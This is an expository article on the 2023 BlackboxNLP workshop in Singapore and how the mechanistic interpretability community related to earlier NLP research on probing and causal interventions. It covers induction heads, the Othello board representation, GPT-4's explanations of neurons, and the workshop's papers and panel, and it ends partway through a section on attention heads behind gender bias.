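# BlackboxNLP 2023 in Singapore and the rise of mechanistic interpretability in language research

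## Two communities studying language models, 2018 to autumn 2023

BlackboxNLP is a yearly workshop on how neural language models work inside. It is part of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how to get computers to handle human language, and usually takes place alongside EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), one of the field's large conferences. Neural networks are called "black boxes" because people can see their inputs and outputs, but nobody wrote the steps in between, which the networks learned from data.

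The sixth BlackboxNLP workshop met in Singapore on 7 December 2023. By then a second group of researchers was studying the same models under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Most of them came from outside NLP, and many had taken up the work because they feared that advanced AI could become dangerous. Their methods overlapped heavily with the NLP researchers', but they published elsewhere, and the two groups did not always read each other's work.

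### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the steps in between roughly as follows.

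The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96). Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a block of feed-forward neurons, which processes each position separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the vector at any position is a running sum of everything added there so far. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for each vocabulary token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Activations are the numbers computed along the way, and weights are the fixed numbers learned in training.

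An attention head at position *i* adds this to the running sum:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_V \, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, and the fractions $A_{ij}$, which add up to one, set how much the head takes from each position. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it carries over. A researcher can therefore study which positions a head reads and what it carries over separately.

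Elhage and colleagues started with the smallest transformers and added layers. A transformer with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". One attention layer adds patterns that involve a single earlier token. With two layers, a head in the second can use the output of a head in the first, and they found something in these models that they had not seen in the smaller ones.

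### Probes, interventions and circuits

The older tool for studying activations is the probe. A researcher runs many sentences through a model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict something about each sentence from them, such as whether its subject is singular or plural. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations carry that information, though the model may not use it.

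To find out whether it does, a researcher needs a causal intervention, which means changing the activation and seeing what happens to the output. The crudest version, ablation, deletes a component or sets its output to zero. In activation patching, a finer method, the researcher records an activation on one input, inserts it while the model processes another, and checks whether the answer shifts accordingly. With enough such tests, a researcher can try to isolate a circuit, a small set of connected components that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on one task.

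The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer models. Given the input "ABABA", where each letter is a token, the model has to predict the sixth token. In the first layer, one head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The vectors at positions two and four then record both that the current token is B and that the previous one was A. In the second layer, the induction head at position five, where the current token is A, attends to the positions that also follow an A, which are two and four. It copies the B from those positions, which raises the score for B. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A standard one-layer model cannot do this, because when its heads read position two, nothing there yet records that A came before.

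*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then examined how much of in-context learning this mechanism explains. The researchers defined in-context learning as a model predicting better the more text it has already seen, and measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. Of the 34 transformers they studied, those with more than one layer acquired most of this ability in a short window early in training. The difference rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on a token's predecessor, one-layer models improved too.

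The best evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from ablation. In small models without feed-forward neurons, almost all in-context learning appeared to depend on the induction heads. The paper included no ablations for its largest models and described its evidence for those as correlational.

Causal evidence has since reached somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing every induction head in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced accuracy on artificial token sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, and deleting the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied how induction heads arise in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). They proved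 that training a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and observed that three of those dimensions account for the induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length. These results do not settle whether induction heads account for most in-context learning on ordinary text in the largest models, as Olsson and colleagues had conjectured.

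### Interpretability within NLP

NLP researchers were publishing close analyses of neural models by 2016, mostly of recurrent networks, which read a text one word after another and which transformers later displaced. Many of these researchers had trouble finding an audience, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the two communities. (Both were among the organisers of BlackboxNLP (2022), so they know the NLP side from within.)

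Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Tal Linzen organised the first BlackboxNLP, held in Brussels on 1 November 2018 (BlackboxNLP, 2018). In their report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), they counted 75 submissions and more than 600 EMNLP attendees who signed up. The work went well beyond probing. Some contributors manipulated the input and measured how performance changed, others built networks that would be easier to explain, and several trained networks on artificial languages such as strings of matching brackets. In July 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, gave interpretability its own track at its annual conference, a date Saphra and Wiegreffe treat as a landmark.

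Doubts about probing date from the first workshop, where Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman showed that probes could identify parts of speech quite accurately from a recurrent network with random, untrained weights. Such a network has learned no grammar, but its activations still encode which words are nearby, and a classifier can learn to predict parts of speech from that information. Later critics faulted probing studies for lacking proper baselines. The deeper objection, that a successful probe shows only a correlation, applied even to well-controlled studies.

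NLP researchers also did causal testing. BlackboxNLP's best paper of 2018, by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, used a probe to find where a language model tracked whether a subject was singular or plural. They then nudged the activations in the direction that would correct the probe's mistakes, which improved the model's own predictions. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of activation patching on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one of which appeared at BlackboxNLP.

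### Circuits, from images to text

The term "mechanistic interpretability" comes from research on images. In March 2020, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying a network neuron by neuron, the way a biologist studies cells. The researchers, all at OpenAI, examined InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, some of which respond to curves at a particular angle. They traced the weights feeding into these neurons and found that simpler curve detectors of similar orientation excited them at each point along the curve, while detectors of opposing orientation inhibited them. They also reported that they could set the weights by hand and get neurons that behaved much like the originals.

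Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Chris Olah with coining the term "mechanistic interpretability" and place its first public use in the Circuits thread, the series of articles that *Zoom In* opened. *Zoom In* itself does not contain the full phrase, but its note on who contributed what includes "mechanistic implementations of neurons". In posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah explained that he wanted to separate circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision and which many colleagues had come to distrust. One senior colleague at Google Brain had told him that all interpretability was "bullshit".

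Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to mark a contrast within computer vision. NLP researchers had borrowed saliency methods only occasionally and relied more on probes, attention patterns and the study of single neurons. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore regard circuit analysis as a break in vision research but a continuation of existing work in language.

Mechanistic interpretability turned to language in December 2021, after researchers from the Circuits thread had joined the AI company Anthropic. Elhage and colleagues defined it as the attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah extended the comparison, likening the weights to the compiled program and the architecture to the machine that runs it. Elhage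 and colleagues also said they did not mean to present all their conceptual points as new, since many were already in other papers.

The community that formed around this work published informally from early on. The journal Distill had set up the Circuits thread as a publishing experiment, with short exploratory articles and an open Slack channel instead of conventional papers. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (November 2022) summarised discussions among people at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI, DeepMind and Conjecture, along with some independent researchers. Most of the field's output up to mid-2023 appeared on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Slack and Discord, or at invitation-only workshops. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* referred readers who could not find a term to the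 Alignment Forum. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) found that the most accessible introductions were still scattered across blogs and lists.

The community stayed away from journals partly out of habit and partly because some members believed that publishing could speed up dangerous AI capabilities. In a forum comment in early 2023, Olah wrote that Anthropic treated no research area as always safe to publish and assessed each release separately, with a formal review for hard cases.

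### What "mechanistic" means

As the work spread, the word loosened. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it tests causal claims about a model's internal parts. The ablation of induction heads qualifies. A probe without an intervention does not, and neither does an experiment that varies the input and records only the output. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's activations or weights counts, which lets the probe in. (Saphra and Wiegreffe also identify two cultural senses, which concern who did the research.)

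The original definition made this drift easy because reverse engineering a network requires looking inside it, and the phrase "reverse engineer" sets no standard for how thorough that examination must be. Some researchers have proposed stricter requirements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require mechanistic explanations to be causal and falsifiable, while others want a complete causal path from input to output. Even the induction head fails to meet that second standard, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern.

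### The complaints of 2023

In the broad sense of the term, NLP researchers had been doing mechanistic interpretability for years, and in 2023 several of them objected publicly that newcomers did not seem to know this. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a long-standing BlackboxNLP organiser, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's representations, but complained that it left out a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas remarked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in a separate post had already been published, and he suspected that its one new technique was unnecessary for many of the findings.

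These are social media posts collected by two authors with a stake in the matter, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was. But at least one case is easy to check. Nanda's widely read guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, while Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to papers from 2020.

NLP researchers had catalogued what individual attention heads do, but the newcomers described the induction head, in which two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this excited people in NLP as well, and they credit the newcomers with much of the field's growth. Charities concerned with AI risk were funding research, and a training programme called MATS had been bringing in people from outside machine learning since 2021.

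Academic publishing was not especially welcoming either. Michael Saxon, who shared the complaint about unread literature, partly blamed ACL rules that restricted when authors could post preprints. Nanda called reworking one of his studies for peer review "a bunch of effort", but he did it hoping to interest academics. The study appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a general machine learning conference.

The two communities had been in contact before the quarrel. BlackboxNLP invited Catherine Olsson, lead author of the induction heads paper, to speak at its 2022 edition. In 2023, after his criticism, Belinkov openly called on mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to NLP venues, and the organisers of the Singapore workshop invited some of them to join a panel.

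## The workshop of 7 December 2023

Six people organised the sixth BlackboxNLP: Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, Sophie Hao of New York University, Jaap Jumelet of the University of Amsterdam, Najoung Kim of Boston University and Google, Arya McCarthy of Johns Hopkins University and Hosein Mohebbi of Tilburg University. All six came from the NLP side. Belinkov had helped run every edition since 2019, and Jumelet's first paper had appeared at the first workshop in 2018. Google and Apple sponsored the workshop. The reviewers included Shauli Ravfogel, who had publicly criticised the newcomers that year, and Saphra and Wiegreffe, who later wrote the history of the two communities.

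The BlackboxNLP (2023) call for papers listed ten topics, including mechanistic interpretability, adversarial examples and the performance of networks on artificial languages. Archival papers ran to eight pages, reported finished work and went through double-blind review. Extended abstracts ran to two pages, were exempt from double-blind review, and could describe work in progress or work already published outside NLP. The extended abstract suited mechanistic interpretability researchers, who could present work from a machine learning conference without writing a new paper.

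In 2023 the organisers also accepted archival papers that were under review elsewhere, as long as the other venue had no objection. BlackboxNLP had not allowed this in 2022.

### Submissions and programme

The organisers received 66 submissions, fewer than the 75 of the first workshop five years earlier. They accepted 29 archival papers and 17 extended abstracts, or 70%, according to their preface to the proceedings. In the preface they also announced 19 guest papers from the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume for papers that the conference accepts outside its main programme. The programme printed in the workshop proceedings instead lists 24 Findings papers and 18 extended abstracts. Late additions would explain both differences.

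Eight of the archival papers got a fifteen-minute talk each. All other work was presented in one 90-minute poster session, with 63 posters by the programme's count. The session was split between a foyer of the convention centre on Sentosa island and an online meeting space.

### How much of it was mechanistic

The abstracts in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Proceedings of the 6th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2023) allow a rough count of mechanistic papers. A paper counts as mechanistic in the narrow technical sense if its abstract reports changing something inside a model and observing the effect on the output, and in the broad sense if its abstract reports any analysis of activations or weights.

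| Archival papers | Total | Narrow sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Posters | 21 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 29 | 4 | 14 |

The four narrow cases are a study of a network that plays the board game Othello, a test of written explanations of single neurons, a method for inserting "memories" into attention layers, and a search for the components behind gender bias. All four were among the eight talks. If the programme committee had drawn those eight at random from the 29 papers, the chance of including all four would have been about 1 in 340. So the committee apparently liked this kind of work, or the four papers were among the best it received, but the count can't show which.

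Two posters are hard to classify. In *Character-Level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Hao Sun and John Hewitt studied the Backpack, an alternative to the transformer that represents each token by several "sense" vectors and predicts the next token from a weighted sum of them. They traced a source of gender bias to the senses of particular Chinese characters and reduced the bias by intervening on those senses. This is a causal intervention on a model's internals, but the Backpack was designed to be easy to interpret. Including the paper would raise the narrow count to five, and a random draw would still have only about a 1 in 80 chance of including at least four of the five. The second poster, Juanhe Tan's paper on chain-of-thought reasoning, intervenes on text the model has written, not on its activations.

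The broad count is less certain, because a generous reading would add three more papers, on pruning word embeddings, on adverbs and on a visualisation tool, and bring it to 17. An abstract can also leave out some of a paper's experiments, so both counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

There are no matching figures for 2022, so these cannot show that mechanistic work at the workshop was growing. The invited speakers give little support to the idea that such work arrived suddenly in 2023. Two of the three speakers invited in 2022, Catherine Olsson of Anthropic and David Bau of Northeastern University, worked on internal mechanisms, and Anthropic was the company at the centre of the new movement. Bau was invited to talk about editing a model's weights directly. His examples included ROME, which locates an individual fact in a language model by causal analysis and then rewrites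 it. Both invited speakers in 2023 were NLP researchers.

### Looking inside without intervening

Most of the papers that fall only under the broad sense continued the older NLP tradition of studying representations, and several were sceptical about what such studies can show. *Why Bother with Geometry?*, by Timothee Mickus and Raúl Vázquez, asked whether a mathematically sound way of splitting a transformer's running sum back into its separate contributions reveals anything useful about how the model behaves. In machine translation models, quantities derived from the split correlated with performance, but they also varied a lot between training runs and seemed to reflect the particular model more than the sentence it was processing.

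In computer vision, researchers can study a neuron by synthesising the input that activates it most. Tanja Baeumel and colleagues adapted this technique to BERT, Google's 2018 language model, by searching the model's space of word vectors for the point that best describes each neuron. The results were informative in places, but single neurons did not correspond to neat units such as words. The researchers called their paper a cautionary tale, and it is relevant to the neuron-by-neuron programme that *Zoom In* had proposed for images.

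*Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages*, by Shunjie Wang and Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, tested transformers on artificial languages roughly as grammatically complex as linguists consider human languages to be. The transformers handled new strings well when these were no longer than the training strings, but did worse than LSTMs, an older, recurrent type of network, on longer ones. Their attention patterns and internal vectors reflected dependencies between symbols and showed signs of counting. The models may have solved the task this way, but the abstract reports no intervention that would confirm it.

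The fifth talk in the broad count was on psycholinguistics. People judge that giving someone a kiss takes less time than kissing them, although the event may be the same. Chenxin Liu and Emmanuele Chersoni looked for this effect in BERT's vectors and found that the vectors encoded a shorter duration for phrases like "give a kiss". When the phrase described a longer activity, however, BERT's similarity scores did not reflect the change of meaning that the construction should produce.

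### Language and behaviour from the outside

The other half of the proceedings treated models mostly as black boxes. Much of this work was about small words that change the logic of a sentence, and some of the more interesting results were about faulty tests.

In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, David Kletz, Pascal Amsili and Marie Candito repeated an earlier experiment on negation and found flaws that weakened its conclusions. They then built a stricter version from pairs of English inputs that differ only in whether a verb is negated. Each input ends in a blank, and the negation determines whether a certain word can fill it or would contradict the preceding text, so a model that understands negation should change its prediction. Of the four models tested (base and large versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa), only large RoBERTa showed the expected trend, and base BERT's predictions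 were mostly unaffected by the negation. Every model still ranked the contradictory word first in a significant number of cases.

Akshat Gupta did something similar for quantifiers. Earlier studies had reported that larger models understand words like "few" worse than smaller ones do, a pattern called inverse scaling. Gupta argued that this pattern came from how those studies measured understanding. Using other measures on models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, Gupta found that the larger models were better at telling "few" from "most", though still not good at it. But Gupta also found inverse scaling for words like "most", where earlier work had not.

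Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" that need a suitable context, typically a negation. "Nobody has ever left" is acceptable, but "somebody has ever left" is not. Different items are acceptable in different contexts, yet researchers had often tested models as if all the items and all the contexts behaved alike. In *NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy*, one of the eight talks, Deanna DeCarlo and colleagues dropped that assumption and compared a broad range of models to see how far architecture, training data and the properties of the items affect performance.

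Another talk, by Aishik Chakraborty, Jackie Cheung and Timothy O'Donnell, dealt with constituents, the groups of words that move together when a speaker turns a statement into a question. The researchers fine-tuned the models BART and T5 to make such rearrangements. The models succeeded on the type of sentence used in fine-tuning but did much worse on others. They often seemed to have learned a surface trick, such as copying the first word of the sentence.

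*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, by Henning Bartsch and colleagues, tested whether a model sticks to one answer when several are correct. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the steps grow by one. On such ambiguous sequences, OpenAI's models were consistent 67% to 82% of the time on average, far above chance, and the more capable models were more consistent. However, they judged their own consistency poorly and usually gave substantial probability to the answers they did not choose. Bartsch and colleagues took this as evidence that even a highly consistent model computes several answers internally. The output probabilities fit that reading, but finding where in the network the competing answers arise, and how the model selects one, would take the methods used in the other half of the proceedings.

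### Does a model use its own reasoning?

Tan's *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems* falls between the two halves. Language models often do better on multi-step problems when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. These steps might produce the answer, or the model might reach it in some other way that doesn't depend on them.

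Tan tested this with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more complicated one. Suppose someone has three bags of four apples each and eats two apples. A chain of thought might be "three times four is twelve, and twelve minus two is ten." In the corresponding causal model, the final answer depends on the intermediate result. If the language model works that way, replacing the twelve with fifteen should change the answer to thirteen. If the answer stays at ten, the language model was not relying on what it wrote.

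Correct answers were closely associated with correct chains of thought. When the chains were correct, the models followed the corresponding causal model "to a fairly large extent", and those that followed it more closely tended to be more accurate. Tan concluded that some models do better at arithmetic at least partly because they use their written steps, while others may also use different internal processes. The experiment changes only the text, so it can detect such processes but not identify them.

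### Abstracts and guest papers

The count above leaves out the extended abstracts, which had some of the most recognisably mechanistic titles. The eight people behind the memory-insertion talk also presented Attention Lens, a tool for "mechanistically interpreting" how attention heads retrieve information. Michael Lepori, Ellie Pavlick and Thomas Serre presented NeuroSurgeon, a toolkit for analysing subnetworks. Abhay Sheshadri, Jannik Brinkmann and Victor Levoso reported evidence of "backtracking circuits" in transformers they had trained to find paths through tree-shaped graphs. Other abstracts were not about mechanisms, including a discussion of the EU's AI Act and a study of moral inconsistency in language models.

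The guest papers from Findings also included work on internals, some of it from the core of the NLP community. Hao, one of the organisers, and Tal Linzen, a founder of the workshop, showed the poster *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, whose title is a causal claim about a model's activations. Belinkov and Shahar Katz presented VISIT, which visualises how information flows through a transformer. The poster session therefore included more research on internal mechanisms than the archival papers alone would suggest.

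### The invited talks

Zhijing Jin, a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and ETH Zurich, opened the day with "Causal NLP: A Path towards Opening the Black Box of NLP". According to the abstract on the workshop's website (BlackboxNLP, 2023), she started from the old objection that probing finds only correlations, and planned to show what causal analysis could add from both outside and inside the model.

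Jin proposed studying models from the outside by treating robustness as a comparison between a human's decision process and the model's. Someone solving a sum about apples knows that the answer would be the same for marbles. If replacing apples with marbles changes a model's answer, the model's decision depends on something that the human's does not. To study models from the inside, she turned to causal intervention and to causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of the effect of a changed input passes through a given component. Activation patching is one way to do this.

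Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, spoke in the afternoon. He had already given the talk, *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning* (Bosselut, 2023), at the University of Maryland on 11 October with the same abstract. The abstract opens with the complaint that even the best methods for interpreting what a model knows "yield few actionable insights" about how to improve the model.

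Bosselut offered two lines of work in response. The first looks for "knowledge-critical subnetworks", sparse sets of connections responsible for a model's ability to encode particular pieces of knowledge. This resembles the search for circuits, but the target is a stored fact rather than a behaviour. The second, an algorithm called RECKONING, has a model absorb new facts into its weights while it is in use and then reason from them. An inner optimisation adjusts the weights to store the facts, and an outer one trains the model to answer questions from the adjusted weights.

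Bosselut's work also shows how loosely NLP researchers were using "mechanistic" by then. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, presented at the main EMNLP conference that week, Hou, Li, Bosselut and colleagues asked whether language models solve multi-step problems by reasoning or by recalling memorised answers. They hypothesised that a model contains an implicit tree of reasoning steps, and looked for it with a new kind of probe, which on its own is mechanistic only in the broad sense.

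### The panel

The panel on mechanistic interpretability came last, from five to six o'clock, after the closing remarks and the awards. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that the organisers set it up because ACL conferences and BlackboxNLP had struggled to attract mechanistic interpretability researchers, who preferred machine learning conferences or started their own workshops. The organisers invited some of them to Singapore, hoping to narrow the divide, and the panel discussed it openly.

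Researchers in the newer community had begun submitting to peer-reviewed general machine learning conferences. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Neel Nanda, one of the best-known of these researchers, acknowledged at the workshop that this effort had not reached specialised NLP venues, where people were pursuing much the same goals with much the same methods.

They blame this partly on the ACL's preprint rules, which the association has since lifted. That is plausible for its main conferences, but the rules do not explain why so few came to BlackboxNLP. The workshop took papers in both 2022 and 2023 regardless of when their authors had posted them online, and its extended abstracts were open to work from other fields. Habit and a preference for other audiences seem more likely reasons. Nanda was a partial exception, as first author on the Othello paper, which was presented in one of the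 morning's two talks.

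## Four papers that looked inside the models

In four of the Singapore talks, researchers changed something inside a model and observed its output. The models were small even for 2023. One was a network with 25 million parameters that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and the others were three sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The results may not hold for today's much larger models. The Othello claim passed its causal test easily, but most of the other claims fared worse in theirs.

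### A game board in the activations

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, a list of the moves does not directly show who holds each square.

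Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the move lists of 20 million randomly generated legal Othello games, without giving it the rules or any board positions. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

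Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board in the activations. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, brought the error down to 1.7%. They concluded that the model stores the board in a nonlinear form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a nonlinear probe may itself be computing the board. An experiment by Li and colleagues partly answers this objection. When they edited the activations until the probe output a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

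Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, re-examined the same network and found that a linear probe works almost perfectly with different labels. Li and colleagues had labelled each square black, white or empty. But the network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

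A small example shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let $t$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then $c = m \times t$, where +1 means black. A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or theirs on white's turn, and white otherwise.

Suppose a linear probe calculates $am + bt + k$ and outputs "black" whenever the result is positive. Getting both black cases right requires $a + b + k > 0$ and $-a - b + k > 0$, which add up to $2k > 0$. Getting both white cases right requires $a - b + k < 0$ and $-a + b + k < 0$, which add up to $2k < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions. So even if the activations encode both values directly, a linear probe on those values cannot determine the colour, but a nonlinear probe can by multiplying them.

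| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, earliest layer | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

As a baseline for these figures, Nanda and colleagues tried a linear probe on an untrained network. It scored about 35%, which is worse than always answering "empty". *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides a more useful baseline by measuring how well the board can be predicted from which player placed each disc, ignoring later colour changes. This method scores 80% for black/white and 81% for mine/theirs. In Garg's re-test, the linear black/white probe reached only 74%, so its score is no evidence that it detected the colour changes. The linear mine/theirs probe reached 99%, which confirms the central claim of the 2023 paper.

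Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the probe reads. To turn one of "their" discs into "mine", they took the probe's direction $d$ for "mine" on that square and added it to the model's running sum $x$ at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. In 1,000 test positions, the researchers compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missed and illegal moves as errors. The model made 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it. The older method of Li and colleagues, which needs several rounds of optimisation, left 0.12. When the intervention erased a disc, the model made 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

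The board representation does not explain everything the network does. From about move 30, the network often found the legal moves before the layer where the probes could recover the full board. The probes also became less accurate late in the game. Interventions still worked at that stage (0.11 errors, against 1.99 without one), so the network was using the board, but it apparently also had shortcuts. When few squares are left, most of them may be legal moves anyway. Nanda and colleagues suggested that several circuits work side by side, but did not isolate them. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the network becomes less reliable as the game goes on, with the probability it gives to illegal moves reaching 7.1% at move 58.

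Two of the three 2023 authors have since revised their account of how the network stores the board. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) reproduced the 99% accuracy and the interventions. The linear probes use 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. The new probe learns a vector for each square, a vector for each state and a way of combining them, and it reaches the same accuracy with 58% as many parameters. Lee and colleagues recovered the old directions from the new probe, so those directions may be projections of a richer structure.

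Two 2025 papers tested the broader idea that such networks learn a model of the game's world. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) disputes that such models rely on the board when they learn something new. The researchers fine-tuned Othello models on small tasks and checked whether they gave the same answer when different move sequences led to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello did no better than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). It seemed to group boards by their legal next moves. These results are compatible with the 2023 interventions, which tested only move prediction, but they are a good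 reason not to call the internal board a general world model.

### Checking what GPT-4 wrote about neurons

Researchers can check a probe against the known board in Othello, but for ordinary text nobody knows in advance what a given neuron responds to. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short English explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real activations.

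In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked whether the explanations were true. They drew 300 neurons at random from the 0.6% whose explanations scored at least 0.8.

Their observational test treats an explanation as a prediction that the neuron fires on all text that fits the explanation and on nothing else. To test the first half, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 fitting words or phrases for each neuron and put them into sentences. To test the second half, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the explanation. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the text that fitted its explanation (the precision), and only 50% of the text it fired on fitted the explanation (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random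 neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's explanations captured something real about these neurons, though they were often wrong.

GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron fired on days only when they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. GPT-4 said another responded to small changes, but it fired just as readily on words for big ones.

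Such explanations could score well because the scoring used only ten pieces of text per neuron, the five that activated it most and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on "2000" but whose explanation is "2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only in text containing "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all pieces of text contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random pieces does is $1-(1-p)^5$, or about $5p$, which is small for a rare word. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the score and F1 was only −0.1, though all 300 had high scores, which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

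A neuron can also respond to years without the model using it to reason about years, so the intervention test changes a neuron's activation and checks whether the output changes as expected. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the model uses a neuron to represent the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tests like this on groups of neurons with similar explanations, covering concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations. They ranked the neurons by GPT-4's score and swapped the activations of the top 1%, then of larger shares up to all of them. Each time, they compared the effect with that of swapping the same number of random neurons.

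On most tasks GPT-4's choices had about as much effect as the random ones. They had more effect for numbers, but still far less than neurons chosen simply because their activations correlated with the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the strongest correlation, still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

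The causal test is less direct than the observational one. It pooled many explanations under broad headings, so it cannot show that any particular explanation is false, and other tasks might have given better results. Still, its results and the error rates together are strong evidence against using these explanations to decide which neurons to edit. At the same workshop, Baeumel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about single neurons in BERT.

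Huang and colleagues also objected to writing the explanations in English. More than 30% of them contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza toppings. They preferred something precise, such as a programming language. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) takes that approach for the Othello network. As Cao and colleagues summarise it, the researchers described each neuron with a logical formula about the board, then searched for neurons that match a given rule. This is much easier for a board game than for ordinary text, because the game's squares and rules provide the terms for the formulas.

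### Finding the heads behind gender bias

GPT-2 small tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he". In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) asked which of the model's 144 attention heads bring this bias to the final position, where the model predicts the pronoun. They built 5,083 such sentences and paired each with one that should produce the opposite pronoun. For example, they paired "The nurse said that" with "The man said that". They then compared three methods that patch activations from the second sentence into the first.

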